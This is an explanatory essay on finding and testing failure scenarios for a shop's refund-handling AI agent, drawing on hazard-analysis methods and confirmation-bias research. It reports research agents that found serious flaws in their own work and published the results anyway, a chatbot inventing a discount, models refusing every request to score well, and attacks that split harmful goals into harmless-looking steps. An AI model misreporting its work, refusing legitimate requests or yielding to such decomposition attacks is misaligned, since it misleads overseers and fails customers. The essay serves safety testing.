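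The British shop owner's unverified story of the fake discount code is a good one to practise on. The first step is to identify what limited the damage, which here was that the owner looked at the £8,000 order in time to cancel it. The next is to change one detail and see whether that would still have happened:

- **A smaller order:** if the customer had spent £80, the owner might never have looked. The loss would have been small, but it could have happened every day.
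- **A shared code:** if the customer had posted the code on a bargain-hunting forum on a Saturday, there could have been dozens of orders by Monday.
- **Faster delivery:** if the warehouse had sent the goods within the hour, there would have been nothing left to cancel.

The owner's check worked partly because the customer was greedy. Requiring someone to review every order with an unusual discount would protect the shop against all three versions, as long as the warehouse waits for the review.

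The household-goods shop can then ask what its own agent, which has powers the British chatbot lacked, would have done. It could invent a 20% discount on a €400 order, confirm it by email from the shop's address, and honour it by refunding €80 once the customer had paid in full. That refund would pass every check in the refund tool. This scenario combines the invented policy with the refund tool, and neither of the shop's existing tests would be likely to find it.

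The change has to be small. A version in which the customer also breaks into the payment system describes a different crime, and is little help in judging how close the shop came to a large loss. Writing down why the change could easily have happened helps, for instance that most of the shop's orders are under £100.

Scenarios built from a near miss are easier to believe than those from a premortem, because most of the events have already happened once and the team invents only the last part. This does not prove that the last part would follow. The near miss also limits which scenarios the team produces. A shop that has only had trouble with discounts will produce more scenarios about discounts, and varying the fake code incident will not lead to one about a sparking kettle. Historical examples can make the method look better than it is, because anyone who knows which disaster came later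 can pick the near miss that resembled it.

### Changing the details of a recording

Developers of self-driving cars can test their counterfactuals in a simulator. Suppose a test driver grabs the wheel because a van is pulling out. The car has recorded its own movements and those of everything its sensors detected. Engineers load the recording into the simulator, keep the software in control past the moment the driver took over, and see whether the car would have hit the van. Waymo has published collisions predicted this way alongside real ones. Engineers can also change the event by making the road wet or having the van pull out half a second earlier.

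The simulation's weak point is predicting how other people on the road would have reacted. The van's driver may have braked because he saw the car slow down. If the simulated car keeps going, the recording doesn't show what he would have done, so the engineers need a model of how drivers react, and a predicted collision is only as reliable as that model.

The shop can do something similar with its recorded conversations by keeping the agent the same and changing the situation. This differs from replaying recordings unchanged, which developers can do to compare a new model with the old one. Take a chat in which a customer asked for €40 back 12 days after delivery and the agent correctly refunded it. The team could rerun it with five delivery dates (12, 29, 30, 31 and 47 days earlier), four amounts (€40, €99, €101 and €400) and three languages. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 tests, all run on a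 copy of the agent whose refunds move no real money.

The customer causes the same difficulty as the van driver. Her next recorded message was "Thanks!", which makes no sense if the agent has just refused, so another model or a member of staff has to play her part. The agent will look safer if they play her as giving up politely than if they have her argue for an hour.

If the agent pays on day 31 in Polish but refuses in English, the team has a failure it can reproduce, which neither a lower confidence score nor a longer list of causes can provide. But the 60 tests are variations on one conversation, so if 20 fail for the same reason, the team should add only one scenario to the set.

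## What do structured hazard analyses find that brainstorming misses?

The shop's premortem produced only causes that someone in the room thought of. Hazard analysts instead go through the system's parts or control actions one by one and ask the same questions about each, including dull ones that nobody would raise in a meeting.

Teams normally use both brainstorming and structured analysis. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) drew on 11 interviews and nine survey responses about how people in industry analyse hazards. The process usually starts with people from several disciplines brainstorming at a whiteboard. A smaller group, mainly safety engineers, then refines and formalises the results.

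*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) reviews three traditional procedures for that second stage (failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees and HAZOP) and a newer one, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. They start from different points, so they produce different scenarios for the shop agent's refunds.

### Starting from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a system's components. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes five steps. The analyst divides the system into components, notes each one's purpose, works out how it could fail (with the cause and effect), scores the risk, and chooses countermeasures.

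The score is severity × occurrence × detection. With ranks from 1 to 5, the product runs from 1 to 125. A high detection rank means that existing checks would probably miss the failure. Three rows for the shop might look like this:

| Component | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Refunds a whole order when one cup was broken | Shop overpays | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
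| Refund tool | Reports success although the payment provider rejected the refund | Customer waits for her money | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Order lookup | Omits the safety recall on a heater | Agent arranges an ordinary return, and the customer uses the heater until the courier comes | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |

The heater comes last, although it is the only one that could burn a house down. The problem is that ranks are not quantities. On the occurrence scale that Sulaman and colleagues used, rank 1 stands for a probability of 0.01% and rank 5 for 50%, so the probability rises 5,000-fold while the rank rises only fivefold. Similarly, a severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2.

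Sulaman and colleagues ran into this problem when they analysed a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision. One row of their analysis described an attacker posing as a measuring device. It scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the lowest product they reported for any row they discussed. They called the number misleading because the car still needs protection from such an attack.

The detection scale is also easy to get backwards. The scale printed in their paper gives a 5 to failures that existing checks will very probably catch, but the worked example gives a 4 to a defect with only a 20–39% chance of being caught. The product for that defect is 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 in the example but would be 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 on the printed scale. The shop would do better to deal with every row of severity 5 first and use the product only to sort the rest.

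FMEA also considers one cause at a time. That works for a broken sensor, but the shop has several safeguards against a late refund and needs to know what could defeat them all.

### Starting from the outcome

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from one bad outcome down to its causes. The branches meet at logical gates. An AND gate requires every cause below it to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one.

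Take the outcome "a late refund goes out and nobody stops it", now that the shop has added a date check to the refund tool and an alert for staff. Three things have to go wrong together:

- The agent approves the refund, because it ignores the deadline (*a*) or because the order record shows the wrong delivery date (*d*).
- The refund tool lets it through, because the date check has a bug (*b*) or because the record is wrong (*d*).
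- Staff do not step in, because they ignore the alert (*c*) or because a wrong record means that no alert appears (*d*).

In logical terms, the outcome is (*a* or *d*) and (*b* or *d*) and (*c* or *d*), which simplifies to:

outcome = *d* or (*a* and *b* and *c*)

One wrong date defeats all three safeguards. Suppose the record is wrong for 1% of late requests, *a*, *b* and *c* each have a 10% chance, and all four are independent. Each safeguard then has a 10.9% chance of failing. Someone who treated the safeguards as separate would cube that figure and expect all three to fail in about 0.13% of cases. The true figure is about 1.1%, more than eight times higher. A brainstorming group could think of the wrong date, but probably wouldn't notice that it appears in every branch.

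A fault tree only shows the possible causes of an outcome that somebody has already chosen. People can also easily overlook a missing branch, as experiments with a fault tree for a car that would not start showed.

### Starting from what should happen

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes a description of how a system should work and looks for ways the system could deviate from it. Sulaman and colleagues describe a team made up of a leader and five or six analysts from different disciplines. The team applies the same short list of guide words, such as "more" and "no", to every part of the design. Chemical engineers developed the method for their plants, where a team might ask what "more pressure" or "no flow" would do in a particular pipe.

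For the shop, the intention might be: "When an item comes back, the agent refunds its price once, to the card used to pay for it."

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No | No money arrives | The card has expired, the payment provider rejects the refund, and nobody tells the customer |
| More | The customer gets more than the limit was meant to allow | She splits a €450 purchase into five orders of €90, and the agent refunds all five without staff approval |
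| Less | The customer gets too little | The agent deducts a voucher that she never used |
| As well as | Something else happens too | The customer gets a refund and keeps a replacement that staff had already sent |
| Part of | Only some of it happens | The agent refunds the teapot but not the cups in the same parcel |
| Reverse | Money moves from the customer to the shop | None, because the agent cannot charge a card |
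| Other than | The wrong thing happens | Someone returns a gift, and the money goes to the person who bought it |

The split purchase belongs in the scenario set. The €100 limit applies to each order, and nobody had asked what happens when one customer places several. The guide word "more" prompts the team to look at the limit and ask how someone could get past it, though the team still has to think of split purchases itself. The "reverse" row is also worth keeping, because the recorded reason will no longer be true if the shop later lets the agent charge for exchanges.

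### When every part works

*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes the crash of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw. The plane's software sensibly prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. It used the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels to judge whether the plane had landed. In an unusual landing, these measurements did not immediately show that the plane was on the ground, and the pilots could not override the software. The thrust reversers deployed nine seconds after touchdown, and the plane overran the runway and caught fire.

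Nothing had broken, so an analyst would not have found this accident by asking how each part might break. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the work of MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, the analyst instead asks when an action would be dangerous, even if every component does what its designers intended. The analysis of the shop's refunds has four steps.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. The losses here are the shop paying money it doesn't owe, a customer not getting money she is owed, or somebody being hurt. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, such as "the shop owes a customer money, and no refund is on its way". The system can stay in such a state for days, which gives staff time to fix it.

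**2. Draw who controls what.** The diagram shows each controller, the actions it can take, and the feedback that tells it what is going on. As a table, the refund part looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Agent | Set the policy, approve large refunds | Alerts, conversations handed over |
| Agent | Refund tool | Request a refund | Order record, "accepted" or "refused" |
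| Refund tool | Payment provider | Order a payment | Confirmation that the provider received the order |

The last column already reveals a gap. Neither the agent nor the staff find out whether the money reached the customer's card.

**3. Find the unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst asks about four cases:

| The action is | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | A customer returns a faulty lamp in time, and the agent never requests her refund |
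| Given wrongly | The agent requests a refund for a made-to-measure blind, which the policy excludes |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent refunds a damaged vase before asking whether the customer wants a replacement, which closes the order |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Staff tell the agent to refund everyone who bought a recalled heater, and it stops after the first 50 buyers |

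The fourth case applies to a batch of refunds, though it can seem not to apply because a single refund has no duration. People skip questions like this when they are free to.

**4. Work out how each one could happen.** Take the customer with the faulty lamp:

- The agent has the right information but misreads the policy and refuses.
- The order record still shows the parcel in transit, so the agent tells her to wait.
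- The agent sends the request, but a network fault stops it from reaching the refund tool.
- The refund tool receives the request and replies "accepted", but never orders the payment.

All four leave her without her money, but each needs a different fix. A better prompt for the model would help only with the first.

### The warning that nobody received

Google uses STPA to look for the causes of outages in its software. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), a USENIX article, describes an outage in 2021. Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources, and a program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed.

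The program delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but no part of the system alerted anyone to the pending change. The reduction took effect on schedule and caused a significant outage.

Engineers had worked hard on calculating the new quota but had paid less attention to the figures the calculation relied on. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus says that developers commonly take care over how software sends commands but spend less time, if any, on how it receives information about what is happening. In one Google analysis, a diagram with only four boxes was enough for the team to see immediately that one controller lacked information it needed to make decisions.

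The outage illustrates the method well, but Google describes it already knowing the cause. Someone who knows that a bad usage figure caused an outage will find that figure in the diagram. Better evidence comes from analyses that people finish before they know the answer, or from analyses of the same system by different people.

### Two analyses of the same car

Sulaman and colleagues made such a comparison with the car's collision-avoidance system. The first author had already analysed the system using STPA for an earlier study. The second author then did an FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results. They didn't measure the time precisely but estimated afterwards that the two analyses took about equally long.

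FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22. The text of the paper says that 13 were common to both, nine came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA. The paper's own matching table gives a slightly different picture, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each:

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 21 | 22 |
| Matched by the other method | 13 | 11 |
| Found by this method alone | 8 | 11 |

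STPA and FMEA together found 30 distinct hazards, if each broad one counts once. STPA found 22 of them (73%) and FMEA found the equivalent of 19 (63%), so a team that used only one of the methods would have missed more than a quarter of the hazards.

Some of the differences follow from how the methods work. Three hazards that only STPA found involve the car braking unnecessarily, and an analyst finds these by asking when a brake signal would be wrong. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals. Only FMEA found the attacker posing as a measuring device and poor performance by the operating system. Neither was among the 14 signals and commands that the STPA analyst examined.

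The authors themselves judged which hazards matched. The first author drew up the list, the second added one match, and the other two reviewed it. Another judge might have counted differently. For example, the paper uses false activation of the brakes as an example of an FMEA failure mode, yet the table shows no FMEA match for the three unneeded-braking hazards. The analyst who used FMEA had worked in industry for 20 years, while the one who used STPA had at most five years' experience. Because only one person used each method, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results came from the method.

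They also worked from patents and published descriptions, and nobody tested a car to see which of the 30 hazards it could produce. The percentages therefore measure agreement between the two lists rather than coverage of the system's actual hazards. Neither list included any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it first warns the driver, who may not react.

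Earlier comparisons favoured STPA more clearly. Sulaman and colleagues summarise a comparison by Fleming and colleagues, which examined a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans. STPA led to 19 safety requirements that neither official analysis included. Ishimatsu and colleagues reported that, for a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA found every cause in the existing fault trees and others that the trees lacked. But the people who made these comparisons had developed or helped develop STPA, and they could read the older analyses before reporting what was missing from them.

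An experiment by Stålhane and Sindre, which Sulaman and colleagues also describe, may be the most relevant for a system that talks to customers. It compared FMEA with misuse cases, which are short descriptions of how someone could use a system in a harmful way. Misuse cases were better for finding failures in interactions with users, and FMEA was better for finding failures in the system's inner workings. The shop needs both, since a customer can talk the agent into a refund and the refund tool can pay the same refund twice.

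### What Google's pilot found

The best-known trial of STPA on ordinary software is a pilot that Falzone and Thomas reported in 2021. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two Google engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They identified defects, and finding these at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 other major incidents".

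Avoiding four major incidents would easily justify the time of two part-time engineers. However, the people who ran the pilot judged the benefit themselves, using incidents that had already happened. Two good engineers who spent five months reading the same designs without STPA would also have found something, and the pilot had no such group for comparison.

Google has since used the method much more widely. The USENIX article reports that Google's engineers have found hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks, and have fixed problems before they caused outages. It doesn't report how many of the scenarios turned out to be impossible. It also doesn't report how many later outages the analyses had missed, so readers can't work out the method's coverage.

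It is also hard to get people to learn and use the method. Holthaus reports that only about half of the people who registered for a three-day workshop came. Those who attended enjoyed it, but most did not try STPA on their own systems. In an earlier two-day workshop, the instructors struggled to teach people how much detail to put in the diagram. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that much of the work can be reused when a system changes, because the diagram shows which control actions the change affects. For instance, if the shop gives its agent a memory, this adds one source of feedback, and the shop needs to review only the actions that depend on that feedback.

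None of this research compares a structured method with brainstorming on the same system. The claim that hazard analysis finds what brainstorming misses therefore rests on how the procedures work and on reports from people who use them. The claim is reasonable because the procedures make people ask about problems such as missing feedback or a batch that stops too soon, but nobody knows how many more real failures people find this way.

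### Complete with respect to the diagram

Advocates of STPA sometimes promise more than a good set of prompts. In *STPA for Software Workshop* (2026), Theo Klein, a reliability engineer at Google (not the Klein who devised the premortem), offers participants a way to build a "comprehensive list of possible outage scenarios". The USENIX article likewise says that there are only four possible types of unsafe control action.

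The four types cover the possibilities well. An action is either given or not, and if it is given, it can be the wrong one, come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. But analysts can only ask these questions about the actions in their diagram. Six actions give them 6 × 4 = 24 questions to answer. If they left out a seventh, they would miss four more questions, and nothing in the finished table would show the omission.

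A careful analyst of the British shop's chatbot would not have drawn an arrow for discounts, because the chatbot had no power to give them. To catch the fake discount code, the analyst would have to treat everything the chatbot tells a customer as a control action, because customers act on it. The household-goods shop could add a row in which the agent "controls" the customer through promises, instructions and explanations. The four questions then produce useful scenarios. For example, the agent fails to tell a customer to unplug a recalled heater, or tells her to post it back before anyone has checked that this is safe.

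Where analysts draw the system's boundary also affects which hazards they find. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) examines FMEA and STPA as tools for machine learning, and notes that STPA models the people and organisations around the technology as well as its components. For example, a diagram that starts at the chat window leaves out the company that supplies the model and the bank that handles payment disputes.

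Holthaus says that STPA narrows a search from millions of lines of code to the few hundred where the dangerous decisions happen, but this doesn't work when a language model makes those decisions. "The agent misreads the policy" is a correct entry in the table, but only tests of the agent can show which policies it misreads, in which languages, and after how much arguing from the customer.

The practitioners who spoke to Martelaro and colleagues also found it hard to apply hazard analysis to machine-learning systems that do not always behave the same way. They had little time and few software tools, and the procedures did not fit how they now develop software. Four years later, Ziosi and colleagues still described the use of established risk-management and hazard-analysis methods on the most advanced AI systems as "comparatively limited".

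### Letting a language model fill in the table

Much of the work is asking the same question about one row after another, which makes it a natural task to try giving to a language model. Researchers have been trying this since at least 2023. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey of the method's use on systems that contain machine learning, lists a case study from that year of STPA with ChatGPT. Models have improved a great deal since then, so results from that period are weak evidence of what a current one would produce.

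The shop can measure that for itself by counting wrong, useful and missed scenarios separately. Suppose a model drafts 50 scenarios for the refund function. Staff find that 20 (40%) are wrong because they depend on powers the agent lacks or on data the shop doesn't keep. Another 18 repeat scenarios the team already has, and the remaining 12 (24%) are useful because they are both possible and new. To find out what the model missed, the team needs a list that somebody made without seeing the draft. If the returns desk and the engineers had written down 16 real scenarios and the draft contains ten of them, the model missed six, or 38%.

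The independent list should come from several people. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that experienced analysts could compile a comprehensive list of hazards for one system and use it to score other analyses. Their results show why one analyst would not be enough. If they had scored the STPA hazards against the FMEA, half would have counted as mistakes. For the same reason, staff should not mark a drafted scenario as wrong just because it isn't on their list, and should run it on a copy of the agent where they can.

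The team should also ask the model to name the control action and the feedback behind each scenario, which makes errors quicker to find. For example, the shop's agent cannot cancel deliveries, so staff can delete a scenario in which it does so in seconds. Before deleting a scenario, they should check that the diagram is right. If the model writes that a supplier's automatic message changed an order to "delivered", and the diagram shows no such message, an engineer may check the order software and find that suppliers have been able to do this for years.

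## How can a list of scenarios be tested by trying to prove it wrong?

A team may find an error in its scenario list by luck, for example when an engineer checking a model's draft learns that suppliers can mark orders as delivered. It can also look for errors on purpose. Anyone who relies on the list assumes that the system can really fail in the ways listed, and that it cannot fail in any other way that matters. Each assumption needs a different kind of test, and people tend to test only the first.

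### Two, four, six

The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this tendency with a number game in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule he had in mind. They could suggest other sets of three numbers, and he would tell them whether each set followed the rule. They were to name the rule once they felt sure of it.

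A typical student guessed "even numbers that go up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Wason said yes each time, so the student grew more confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students named it without first announcing a wrong one. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown the student that the guess was too narrow.

Psychologists took the result as a classic case of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of what others had called confirmation bias is better understood as a positive test strategy, in which people try cases they expect to have the property they are interested in. People can do this without wanting to protect a favourite idea, and whether it works depends on how the guess and the truth overlap. In Wason's game, the guess lay entirely inside the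 true rule, so every example that fit the guess would get a "yes". If the rule had been "even numbers that go up by two and stay below 100", the same strategy would have exposed the error as soon as somebody tried 200, 202, 204.

### Listed failures and real ones

The same reasoning applies to a scenario set. Let H be the failures that the shop's team has imagined and T the failures that its agent can really produce. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of conversation, the agent mishandles 40 of them, and the team has listed 20, of which ten are real:

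| | Agent fails (T) | Agent copes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed (H) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Not listed | 30 | 950 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 25%, as in the earlier example. If the team tests all 20 listed scenarios and the tests are reliable, it will learn that ten are real and ten are not. However often it repeats those tests, it will not find any of the other 30 failures, because only a test outside H can find them.

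However, a test outside H usually finds no failure. If the team picks an unlisted kind of conversation at random, the agent has a 30 ÷ 980, or about 3%, chance of mishandling it. A test inside H has a 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, chance of showing that the list is wrong, because the agent correctly handles 10 of the 20 listed kinds. When failures are rare, as they are here, positive tests are often the quickest way to find an error in a belief.

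But the two errors are not equally harmful. An imaginary failure wastes staff time on an unneeded safeguard, while a missing one leaves customers unprotected. With these figures, a random test outside H is the better choice for correcting the list if a missing failure is more than about 16 times as harmful as an imaginary one (50% ÷ 3.06%). If the returns desk can identify 100 kinds of conversation that contain 20 of the missing failures, testing one of those at random raises the chance of finding a missing failure from 3% to 20% and lowers the threshold from 16 times to 2.5.

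This sum undervalues tests inside H, which also show the team which failures it has to fix. These tests are the better choice when a listed failure could injure someone, when safeguards are expensive and many rows look doubtful, and after any change that might bring back an old failure. After OpenAI identifies a way a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tests and repeats them on later models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that these tests measure known risks.

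### Do professional testers look outside?

In software testing, a positive test uses input that the specification says the program should accept, such as an order for three cups. A negative test uses input it should not accept, such as an order for minus three cups. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, found that testers favoured positive tests. Greater expertise and more complete specifications reduced this bias but did not remove it. A shop that specifies what its agent must refuse, as well as what it must do, therefore gives its testers more cases to test.

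Calikli and Bener (2010), in *Empirical Analyses of the Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias*, used tasks based on Wason's to measure confirmation bias in software developers and testers. People trained in logic and mathematical proof showed less bias, but years of experience in development or testing made no significant difference. The bias also correlated with defects in the code, though this doesn't show that it caused them.

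Rewording the task may help people more than warning them about bias. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues asked people playing Wason's game to find two rules, DAX and MED, where every set of three numbers that was not a DAX was a MED. About 60% were right on their first attempt. They could keep trying positive examples, because a positive example of one rule was a negative example of the other. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* points out that solving the game does not strictly require trying to refute one's guess. The shop could ask its testers to work out two rules, one for who gets a refund and one for who is refused.

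### What single messages miss

A team can test hundreds of scenarios and still stay inside H if the scenarios all share an assumption. One common assumption is that the customer sends only one message. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that, according to the guide, a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth.

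Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes an example from the guide in which a user planning a romance scam gradually presents it as helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with money. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan. Anthropic therefore has a second model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. If the tested model gives even one bad reply, the whole conversation fails.

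Under that rule, long conversations fail more often even when the user's persistence has no effect. If every reply has an independent 2% chance of being bad, a conversation with ten replies has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% chance of failing. To find out whether persistence makes the shop's agent more likely to give a bad reply, the team should record which reply failed and check whether the tenth is bad more often than the first. Some evidence suggests it would be. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes research at the Swiss university EPFL in which an automated attacker broke harmful goals into innocent-looking steps. For some models, this roughly doubled the rate at which agents completed the harmful task.

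Counting refusals can mislead as well. Anthropic's example is a model that scores perfectly by refusing every question about suicide but fails the people who need help. Similarly, an agent that refuses every refund will pass the shop's day-47 test. The team can catch this by also testing the same request on day 29, when the agent should grant it.

After reading the safety report for the Claude 4 models, the blogger nostalgebraist asked in *nostalgebraist's shortform* whether Anthropic would have observed the same things even if the model had been deceptive. A tester can ask this about any reassuring result. If a faulty agent would probably have passed too, the test was not a disconfirming one.

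### Raising an objection and ignoring it

Raising the right objection helps only if someone follows it up. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research tasks to eight AI agents, which planned studies, ran them, wrote them up and reviewed their own reports. One agent generated its own data and concluded from it that no model could detect slips with more than 85% accuracy. In its discussion, it asked whether the data might be harder than real data, wrote "This is plausible", and then dismissed the idea with three arguments that didn't address it. A model had reached 100% accuracy on an earlier version of the data.

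Another agent announced that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4% at forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems. But the network had learned almost nothing, explaining about 8% of the variation in the data when the agent had noted that more than 60% was typical. The agent called the result "uninterpretable" in its own review but still opened the abstract with it.

In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), an agent identified a serious flaw in its work and left it in place. An AI judge labeled the runs, and on a sample of 50, its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts across all types of failure. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for this type alone, and they are less confident about failures that require judging an agent's reasoning.

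They suggest, but did not test, having the software around an agent reject any report in which the agent writes that its own result is uninterpretable, until the result or the claim changes. The shop can apply a similar rule to its staff, who may close an objection only by changing the test, the list or the claim, or by giving a reason that the person who objected accepts. This rule doesn't help with objections that nobody raises.

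### Testing one belief

Suppose the shop's team believes that the agent never refunds the wrong person. In the team's closest test, a customer with two orders asks for a refund on "my order". That test cannot refute the belief, because the refund goes to her whichever order the agent picks.

The team first writes down the belief and defines its terms. "The wrong person" means anyone not owed the money. Nobody can score a test involving a returned gift unless the policy specifies whether the buyer or the recipient is owed the money.

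Next, the team states what would refute the belief, which here is a single refund to the wrong person. The condition must be one that could occur. One agent that Fei and colleagues studied set out to show that research combining three technologies was still an emerging field. It would give up the claim only if, among other things, more than half of the papers combined all three, but by its own count only about 0.67% did. To check that the test can detect a wrong refund, the team can rig a copy of the agent to refund a stranger's order and see whether the test reports it.

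The team then estimates how likely each possible test is to expose the error if the belief is false:

| Test | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A customer with one order asks for a refund | 1% |
| A customer with two orders says "my order" | 0% |
| A customer gives only her name, which another customer shares | 20% |
| A customer mistypes her order number and gives a stranger's | 30% |

These are guesses, but they are enough to rule out the first two tests. The team chooses the mistyped-number test and writes down the rule for judging the result before anyone runs it. The test consists of 100 differently worded conversations with a copy of the agent. A single refund to a stranger refutes the belief. If the software crashes during a conversation, the team discards that conversation and repeats it. Because the rule is already written, an engineer can't decide afterwards that an embarrassing conversation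 was unrealistic.

Writing down predictions before running a test, which researchers call preregistration, makes wrong predictions harder to forget. *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding*, an online post about how the software around a model affects the model's safety scores, reports that three of its five preregistered predictions about the direction of an effect were wrong.

Finally, the team records the result, whatever it is. If three of the 100 refunds go to strangers, the belief is false, so the team adds a scenario and has the refund tool compare the email address on the order with the customer's. If no refunds go to strangers, the team should record only that this test did not disprove the belief, and leave how much safer the agent is to a separate estimate.

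### Recording reasons for doubt

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough and colleagues set out in a 2015 report of that name, engineers argue that a system is safe by looking for defeaters and ruling them out. Suppose the shop now claims that refunds reach only the right person because the tool compares email addresses, and offers 100 passed tests as evidence. Three kinds of defeater could apply:

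| Defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A couple share an email address, and the agent refunds his order instead of hers |
| Undermining | The evidence | The test script checked that a refund went out, but not whose card received it |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | All 100 conversations were in English, and many customers write in Polish |

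Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. If the shop fixes the script and repeats the tests in Polish, it has eliminated two of the three defeaters. A team that never thought of the couple would score two out of two, so a perfect score can mean that the team did not look very hard for defeaters.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) also ask engineers to record each defeater and how they resolved it, so that later reviewers can see which doubts the engineers have already considered. The engineers should be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision, although they may accept a small risk if they state it openly.

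Developers of advanced AI already write arguments that defeaters could be attached to. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a series of numbered claims. One is that, given the company's assessment, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One of the listed limitations is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which would weaken that assessment. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is close to a claim about coverage, and a serious danger that the threat models left out would rebut it.

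Language models can propose defeaters too. Gohar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CoDefeater* on the safety arguments for two systems. The models suggested some defeaters that experts already knew and some feasible new ones. This is encouraging for models that are now old, but two systems are too few to show how many defeaters a model would miss.

A model's objections to a scenario should be treated as reasons to run tests, not as proof that the scenario is wrong. The online post on scaffolding found that telling models to look for bias or "rigorously reconsider" made them abandon correct answers on a test of social bias. Scores fell by 2.3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. But on questions about common misconceptions, prompts that focused on misconceptions improved the answers.

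### Assigned and sincere critics

A manager can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the list. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of laboratory experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unchallenged expert advice.

Someone who really disagrees may be even more useful than an appointed critic. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that sincere dissenters prompted other people to produce more and better solutions than devil's advocates did. This may be because people easily discount an objection from someone who is only playing a part. The finding is compatible with Schwenk's, which came from comparing an appointed critic with no critic.

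The shop should therefore start by looking for someone who already thinks the list is wrong, perhaps a returns clerk who is sure that customers will split their purchases. If everyone agrees with the list, the shop can appoint someone to argue against it. Either way, someone with the power to delay a launch must take the objection seriously. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had made some of its own testers uneasy, and then had to withdraw it.

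### Comparing explanations

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is a way for one person to challenge her own favourite explanation. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible explanation, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and rejects the explanations that have the most evidence against them. Suppose the shop's refunds double in a week:

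| Evidence | Faulty kettles | New model is too lenient | Organised fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds have doubled | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The rise affects every product | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Most claims come from long-standing customers | Fits | Fits | Against |

The doubling fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help the team choose between them, though someone who already suspected fraud would see it as proof. The only explanation with no evidence against it is that the new model is more lenient. The team should now try to refute that one too, for example by giving the old and new models the same requests.

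The method has done poorly in trials. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias only in people without professional experience as analysts. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. They report that the analysts trained in it did not follow all of the steps, that the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and that it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

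*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than the control group's. Statistically correcting the estimates and averaging them across several analysts improved accuracy substantially. Asking five people separately how likely each explanation is, and averaging their answers, is probably a better use of the shop's time than filling in a larger table.

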